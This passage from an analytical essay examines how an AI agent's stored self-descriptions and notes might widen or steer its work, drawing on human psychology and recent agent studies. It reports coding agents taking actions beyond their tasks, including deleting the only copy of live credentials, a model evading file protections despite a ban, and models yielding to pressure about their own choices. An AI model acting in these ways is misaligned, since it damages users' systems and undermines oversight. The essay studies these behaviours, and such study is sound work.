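| edited | built up under the edited version | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| original, restored | the same memory | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the original text while keeping the memory did not restore the original behaviour. The score for decisive style had risen by 5.0 points, and 3.4 points of that rise (68%) remained.

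The first two rows are the clearest evidence that a self-description can steer a model, because only the description changed between them. But the edited version also included instructions to keep caveats to a minimum and to prefer a next step over a long explanation, and it's not surprising that a model follows instructions. A version with only "you are decisive" would have been a better test of description alone.

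The memory has a similar problem because it came from repeated messages in which users asked for speed, including one that asked the agent to remember that its team valued momentum over completeness. An agent that recalls this and gives a quick answer may simply be doing what its users want. To find out whether the edited self-description had a lasting effect of its own, Tallam would have needed an agent that received the same requests but kept the original description throughout. If that agent also scored about 5.4, the edit would have had no such effect.

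Tallam later ran a pilot on ten tasks with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without using a model as judge. This time the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. After Tallam restored the original self-description, the answers still differed in meaning from the original ones about 80% as much as the answers given with the edited description and the memory had. But the 50 items were the same whatever the self-description, so the restored agent's input seems to have contained no trace of the edit. The difference more likely came from the extra text itself or from ordinary variation between answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate an effect of memory from a general effect of changing the context.

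It is still reasonable to think that removing a sentence from an identity file may not be enough if other stored text leads the agent to behave the same way, just as an agent can relearn a deleted rule from its log.

### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

A model can also have relevant information and fail to use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases the model chose to move into a wall, even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked about the same position.

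These three cases are only illustrations, and the researchers asked the question separately from the decision, so the model may have worked out that the way was blocked only because they asked. But a larger analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers found 682 points at which the model's preferred move changed while it was reasoning. Its answers about its surroundings switched between correct and incorrect at only 14 of them (2%), so changes in what it could report explained very few of the changes in its preferred move.

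A sentence in the model's reasoning could have a much stronger effect. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning to add a statement that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95, while a neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10%.

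The added sentence named a move, whereas "that way is blocked" only gives a reason to avoid one. "I keep this project healthy" doesn't name an edit either. To act on it, the model would have to notice a problem, decide that the problem made the project less healthy, and decide that fixing it was part of the job. It could fail at any of these steps and still describe itself correctly when asked.

### Specific intentions and broad traits

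Research suggests that models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour better when they concern a specific task than when they concern broad personality traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about themselves and then tested their behaviour on four tasks. On three of these, which measured risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (going along with others' opinions), the models' answers about the specific task correlated with their behaviour at about 0.40 on average. Their answers about broad traits had almost no relation to what they did.

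Those results come from questionnaires and tasks in the same conversation. When the researchers put them in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to about zero, and only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive relation across all the tasks. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent but didn't make their behaviour match those reports. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had similarly found that assigned traits showed up reliably in models' self-reports but not in sycophancy or risk-taking.

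An agent's notes partly undo this separation. When the software loads an old self-description into a new session, the description is back in the same context as the task, where self-reports predicted behaviour best. If the results carry over to notes, "I run the tests before I save a change" should affect an agent's work more than "I am a guardian of code quality". Trait inference would then be less dangerous than it sounds, because the grandest descriptions would affect behaviour least.

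That conclusion is tentative because correlations don't show that the self-reports caused the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that models tended to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it, so the questionnaire may have acted as a weak instruction. Where a description is placed may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that still had a character's description in their context but could stop speaking as that character once its system-level support was gone.

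### When the agent reads "I keep this project healthy"

Suppose an agent wrote this sentence after a week of repairs, and the software loads it at the start of every session, as OpenClaw does with its identity file.

A user now asks the agent to correct a misspelled name on the invoice page, and while doing this the agent comes across an unused function and an outdated library. If it treats the sentence as a standing aim rather than a record of what it did last week, dealing with both becomes part of its job. Unlike correcting a name, keeping a project healthy has no natural end, so the agent could keep finding more to do.

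A self-description is most likely to widen an agent's work when the request leaves its limits unstated. Agents already overstep in such cases. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It took actions outside the task in 17.1% of runs without the statement and 0.0% with it. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

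None of those agents needed a flattering self-description to go too far. A sentence about project health could strengthen the tendency to go too far or add little to it. The closest evidence that standing text can broaden an agent's work comes from *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), which tested files of project instructions that coding agents load automatically. The agents generally followed the instructions, so they tested more and explored more widely, but their success rate did not improve significantly. A line about the agent's own role might have a weaker effect, because it is not an instruction.

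How freely the software lets an agent act also matters. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three products that let the agent act more freely overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. An agent's notes may still lead it to propose deleting the unused function, but if it has to ask first, the user can refuse.

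A clear instruction should usually override the sentence. If the user adds "change only the name and leave everything else alone", the agent would be disobeying if it treated the library as part of the job. The results with an explicit statement of scope support this, although such statements don't always work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that an explicit ban in a project's standing instructions stopped two of three models from getting around file protections, while the third continued.

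Hao and Ho's experiment can't show how often a self-description would prevail in such a conflict, because their operator explicitly left the decision to the model. Their setup is closer to a request such as "do whatever you think the project needs". With a request like that, the self-description would have the most room to influence the agent, but the user would also have the least reason to complain.

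The sentence might sometimes make the agent do less. An agent described as keeping the project healthy might refuse to delete a file whose purpose is unclear, or report the outdated library instead of replacing it. Counting edits alone would miss this, because an agent could make fewer edits and still be following the sentence.

No published experiment appears to have given some new sessions a self-description that an agent wrote while reflecting, withheld it from others, and compared the work. Ng and colleagues let simulated characters revise their own profiles, but every decision prompt also included the original profile, so the effect of a revision is hard to isolate. Researchers also haven't compared "I keep this project healthy" with a lower-level note about the same work, such as "I fixed a failing test", or with the same claim in the past tense. "I kept this project healthy last week"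 is just as high-level under the by-test, but it gives an agent much less reason to think the job is unfinished.

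## Where does the human analogy hold, and where does it break down?

If a programmer and a software agent each spend a week repairing the same project, both might then write, "I kept the project healthy." Both sentences are at the same level under the by-test, but they may have different origins. According to action identification theory, the programmer prefers larger meanings, and she can keep one in mind because she is good at the work. The agent's sentence may come from its prompt, its training text and whatever its notes still contain. These two explanations often lead to different predictions, so experiments could show which fits the agent better.

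### What pushes descriptions up

An agent may lack the human wish for larger meanings and write high-level descriptions only because it is following its reflection prompt. That wish may also be weaker in people than the theory implies, since they often chose the lower-level description in the large replications.

The best argument that the analogy holds is that a model could learn the upward drift from human writing without having the motive behind it. If people drift upward, many of the diaries, project reports and biographies they write will start with tasks and end with missions, and a model that learns to continue such texts may learn the same drift. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives this idea some support. It argues that language models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one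 of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant is something like a character in a story, it may describe its work as human characters do.

This could change as training changes. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, expresses less confidence that the idea fully explains how assistants behave. It also raises the concern that models with longer and more intensive later training will be less like characters. A habit that came from human text might then fade, or the later training might strengthen it.

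The inheritance argument is also weak because a model learns from what people chose to write for readers, which may differ from how they thought about their actions. The baseball star who says he just swings a bat adds a low-level description to the text, whatever he was thinking. Conventions also vary by kind of document. Programmers usually list mechanical changes in a changelog and name achievements in an annual review. A model would probably learn both conventions and match its descriptions to the kind of document, with no general tendency toward higher-level ones.

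To test this, researchers could have programmers and a model describe the same work in both formats several times. The programmers' descriptions would probably change with the format too, but their behaviour is further evidence of what they have in mind. Someone who thinks of herself as restoring the build keeps working until it runs, even if she later writes "edited line 40" in the changelog. If the model has only learned conventions, asking for a changelog should remove the rise completely. If it kept adding larger purposes to its changelogs, neither the prompt nor the conventions would easily explain that.

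### What pushes them back down

When the salesman forgets the price during a call, he has to go back to the script. But an agent that reflects at two in the morning isn't repairing anything at the time, so no test will fail if it writes that it keeps the project healthy.

A nightly reflection is more fairly compared with a diary entry than with a sales call. A person writing a diary isn't acting either, and the theory doesn't rule out her describing her day in grand terms. She will run into difficulties when she goes back to work, and the agent may too. If a test fails during its next session, the agent will probably start writing about error messages and line numbers, much as the cook starts thinking about the kettle.

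A programmer who struggled with a task remembers the struggle, but an agent's stored description changes only if the software records the failure, the next reflection includes that record, and the model treats it as a reason to revise the description. Reflection after failure, as in Reflexion, provides part of this process, though it depends on a prompt that a person wouldn't need. It also works best when a task has a clear point of failure, which keeping a project healthy does not.

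Even good feedback on results may leave a wrong description in place. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers and adjust the settings used to train other models, and checked whether their actions worked and whether their explanations were correct. In the task where the models could observe little of what decided the outcome, success was 31 percentage points more common than correct explanation. In the other task, correct explanation was 30 points more common than success. The combined difference of 61 points has a wide margin of error (33 to 91), and the study covered only two tasks. Still, an agent that gets good results for reasons it misunderstands receives no signal that its account is wrong. The same is true of people, so feedback on results is a limited check on self-descriptions in both cases.

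People and models should describe their work differently when the record omits signs of trouble. Researchers could give programmers and agents an easy and a hard version of a repair that end in the same edits, then keep only the edits in the log. Programmers who had the hard version should give lower-level descriptions when asked soon afterwards what they did, because they remember the difficulty. A model reading the log in a new session should describe both versions alike. If the model gave lower-level descriptions once the researchers restored the error messages, the text of the log would be affecting its descriptions in the way that difficulty affects a person's.

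### What practice changes

As a pianist practises, her fingers need less attention and she can think about the music. A model with fixed weights doesn't develop this way between sessions, because its hundredth repair starts from the same parameters as its first. It also has no beginner's stage, since it can call an edit "restoring the build" in its first session.

An agent can get some of the same benefit from tools. Suppose it writes a script that runs the tests, changes the version number and publishes the software. It can then publish a release with one command, and the individual steps no longer take up space in its input. Its log has one entry, "published the release", instead of ten, and its next reflection starts from that entry. The script does roughly what automaticity does for the pianist, and it could raise the level of the agent's descriptions for a similar reason.

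But the skill is in the file, so an agent loses it if someone deletes the script, and another agent gains it as soon as someone copies the script over. Written instructions are a poorer substitute than a script because the model still has to read and carry out every step.

Continued training would make the comparison much closer. If developers trained a model on its own successful repairs, it might carry them out more reliably without any notes. Its self-descriptions might also change, even without being trained directly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations followed the behaviour as it shifted, although the example explanations used for training stayed the same. That result doesn't concern the level of a description, but it suggests that a model's account of itself can change as its skills improve.

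If the training data included the agent's notes, however, the model could just learn to repeat "I am a guardian of code quality". An experiment could avoid this by removing all self-descriptions from the data and training the model on repairs in one obscure programming language but not another. If skill raises the level of self-descriptions as it does in people, the model should describe its work at a higher level only in the language it was trained on. If the prompt or general writing habits are responsible, the level should be the same in both languages. Without any training, and with its notes and scripts removed, the model should describe its hundredth repair just as it described its first, which would be unusual for a person.

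### What is left of the details

People can usually return to the details of something they are doing. An awkward cup was enough to make regular coffee drinkers think about lifting and swallowing. Recalling the details of a past action is harder, and here human memory resembles a language model's rewritten memory more than one might expect.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and a colleague had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who had little outside reason to write the essay shifted toward the position they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said they had held the same opinion then. Students in a control group easily remembered their earlier opinions. The new opinion had apparently replaced the old one without the students noticing.

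An agent that rewrites its notes can lose the earlier version in the same way. If it keeps its raw log, it can do much better than the students, because it can find exactly which line it changed a year ago, but it has to use the log. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 language models choose the better of two answers and then told them, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their choice and their reasons for it were still in the conversation. When the conversation contained the choice but no reasons, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting the false statement 1.5% of the time to 51.7%, even though the recorded choice contradicted it.

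Wu presents this jump as a general result in the abstract, but removing the reasons made only four of the 15 models significantly worse. Six still rejected the false statement nearly every time. A short record is enough for some models, but others seem to need the reasons too. This supports storing an agent's reasons for a change along with the change.

A programmer's memory of a particular repair should fade gradually, and she will probably fill the gaps with how she usually works. An agent's accuracy should depend on whether the entry still exists. With a raw log, it could answer as well after a year as after a day. With rewritten notes, it could lose line 40 overnight and then, like the programmer, offer plausible steps in its place. Asking both about the same repairs after a day, a month and a year would test whether they forget in these ways.

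### Do both make up their reasons?

Sceptics often say that language models only confabulate, giving plausible reasons that had no part in what they did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes supporting evidence from a study by Turpin and colleagues, in which the correct answer came first in every example in a prompt. The models then tended to choose the first answer to new questions too, but when they explained their choices, they generally gave other reasons and didn't mention the answer's position.

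People do something very similar. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had influenced them when asked. In another of their studies, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

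Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, not by looking up the real ones. Their explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible. This could help explain upward drift in both people and models. Keeping a project healthy is a plausible reason for almost any repair, so it will come to mind whether or not anyone was thinking of it while editing the code.

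The human evidence has limits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that effects measured across a group can't establish what any one person was able to know. Across all the word pairs in the Tide study, memorising them raised the expected answers from 10% to 20%. About half the students who gave such an answer would therefore have given it anyway, and they may have been right not to mention the words. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they know how they made it. A shopper may know that she compared the four pairs and chose the last, but not why it appealed to her. Both objections also apply to the study of answer positions, so they don't make people look better than models.

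Twenty-two years later, Wegner went further and argued that people infer even their own intentions. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) proposed that people feel they willed an act if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought matches the act, and they notice no other cause. They tested the importance of timing with 51 students. Each student shared a computer mouse with a helper secretly working for the experimenters, and the two moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects. The student heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the helper forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the student heard its name 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it.

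On average, students rated these forced stops as 52% intended, close to the 56% for stops they were free to make. The ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just after. Hearing a word didn't make students stop nearer to the object on the free trials, so they probably hadn't caused the forced stops themselves.

The study is famous, but its evidence is limited. The helper often failed to force the stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. Also, because two people were holding the mouse, a rating near the middle of the scale isn't a large error.

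Wegner and Wheatley listed the 1984 emergence experiments among the cases in which people presume an earlier intention after they have acted. That reading fits the theory, but the researchers didn't ask participants in either experiment what they had meant to do beforehand.

A language model can make a similar mistake. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey had Claude Opus 4.1 (now well behind current models) read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked about the answer, the model normally said it had been an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time inserting the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" while the model processed the sentence. The model now more often said it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation for why bread had come to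 mind. Inserting the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

As with the swan, a planted thought that came before the act and matched it led to a claim that the act was intended. The reason was invented, but the claim depended on something inside the model from before the answer, not only on a plausible reading of the conversation. So it is too strong to say that the model merely confabulates, at least within a single session. Lindsey also stressed that such abilities are highly unreliable. In a related test, the model detected and named an inserted concept only about 20% of the time.

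Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as states, not just be affected by them. When they pushed four other models toward a concept using only the prompt, the models often reported that someone had tampered with their internal activity. The models seemed to detect something unusual without being able to tell what kind of thing it was. But Singh and colleagues acknowledge a less demanding view, on which we learn about our own minds by the same kind of inference we use for other people's. Nisbett, Wilson and Wegner all thought that human self-knowledge works largely like this, so failing the stricter test wouldn't clearly separate models from people.

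Models can also describe some of their general tendencies accurately. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to weigh the features of options such as apartments in particular ways, then asked how heavily they were weighing each feature. According to Singh and colleagues, the models reported the weights accurately but may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), an overview, concludes that models can have special access to their own workings on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

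The main remaining difference is what the person and the model can draw on after the act. On Friday, the programmer still has the brain that did Monday's repair, with whatever traces the repair left. An agent that starts a new session on Friday has the same weights, from which it may be able to infer how it usually chooses, but it no longer has the internal activity behind Monday's edit and can learn about that particular edit only from stored text.

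In an experiment reported in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), two models correctly reported a secret choice in all 160 cases where their input contained one, along with the reason if one had been supplied beforehand. When there was no earlier choice, they later explained whichever one they happened to make first. An agent reflecting on a log that records only its edits is in a similar position, because the log contains no earlier intention for it to report. A plan saved before the edit would give it one, and would be better evidence of intention than most people have for their own acts.

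If this is right, the programmer should describe what she had in mind on Monday more accurately than a colleague who has the same log. Researchers could check both answers against a sealed note she wrote before starting. The agent, asked in a new session, should do no better than an equally capable model from another company given the same log. It might do better if the researchers asked before Monday's session ended.

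### Who supplies the new meaning

In the 1984 experiments, participants got the new meaning from an article or a questionnaire. A language model agent can get one from a user, a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) or an earlier note.

People and models are both easy to mislead about what they have done. In the same project, Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI-written answers and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and some justified the rejected answer using details that appeared only in it. Wu's models usually had the earlier conversation to check, so a calm false statement fooled most of them less often. But when someone openly pressed them to change a choice, the typical model gave in 91% of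 the time. The models were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice if their original preference had been weak. This loosely resembles action identification theory's prediction that people without a firm larger meaning in mind are open to a new one.

The sources differ in authority, which has no close parallel in the coffee experiment:

| Where the meaning comes from | How the model is likely to treat it | Nearest human case |
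|---|---|---|
| a user's remark | as an opinion or request to go along with | the experimenter's questionnaire |
| a system prompt | as an instruction | a job description |
| an earlier note | as its own record | a diary entry |

A model that repeats its system prompt's description of it may only be following instructions, like an employee quoting her job title. A self-description based on the model's own earlier notes is closer to the human case, because models tend to stick with what is presented to them as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model changed its mind less often when it could see its earlier answer. When the researchers attributed that answer to another model, showing it made no significant difference (the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden).

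This resembles the commitment effect that Wegner and colleagues couldn't rule out in the college experiment. It also means an agent could find a user's flattering phrase harder to drop once it has copied the phrase into its notes in the first person. People also forget where their ideas came from, but a developer could prevent this in an agent by storing the source with each note.

A weak suggestion might also change a person's behaviour before her self-description, but an agent's notes before its edits. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed people's behaviour or bodily reactions. In most of them, people's reports of their feelings or motives didn't change significantly. The coffee drinkers likewise changed the volume more clearly than their answers. Models that play an assigned character, by contrast, have often changed their self-descriptions more than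 their behaviour.

A further test could distinguish openness to a new self-description from obedience. Researchers would have a model describe some repairs either line by line or by their purpose, then suggest that it had been protecting users' privacy. Action identification theory predicts that people would accept this suggestion more readily after the line-by-line description. If a model is only responding to authority, its acceptance should depend on whether the suggestion came from the system prompt, a user or its own notes, and hardly at all on how it had described the repairs. The experiment would also need a condition with no prior description, which the college experiment lacked.
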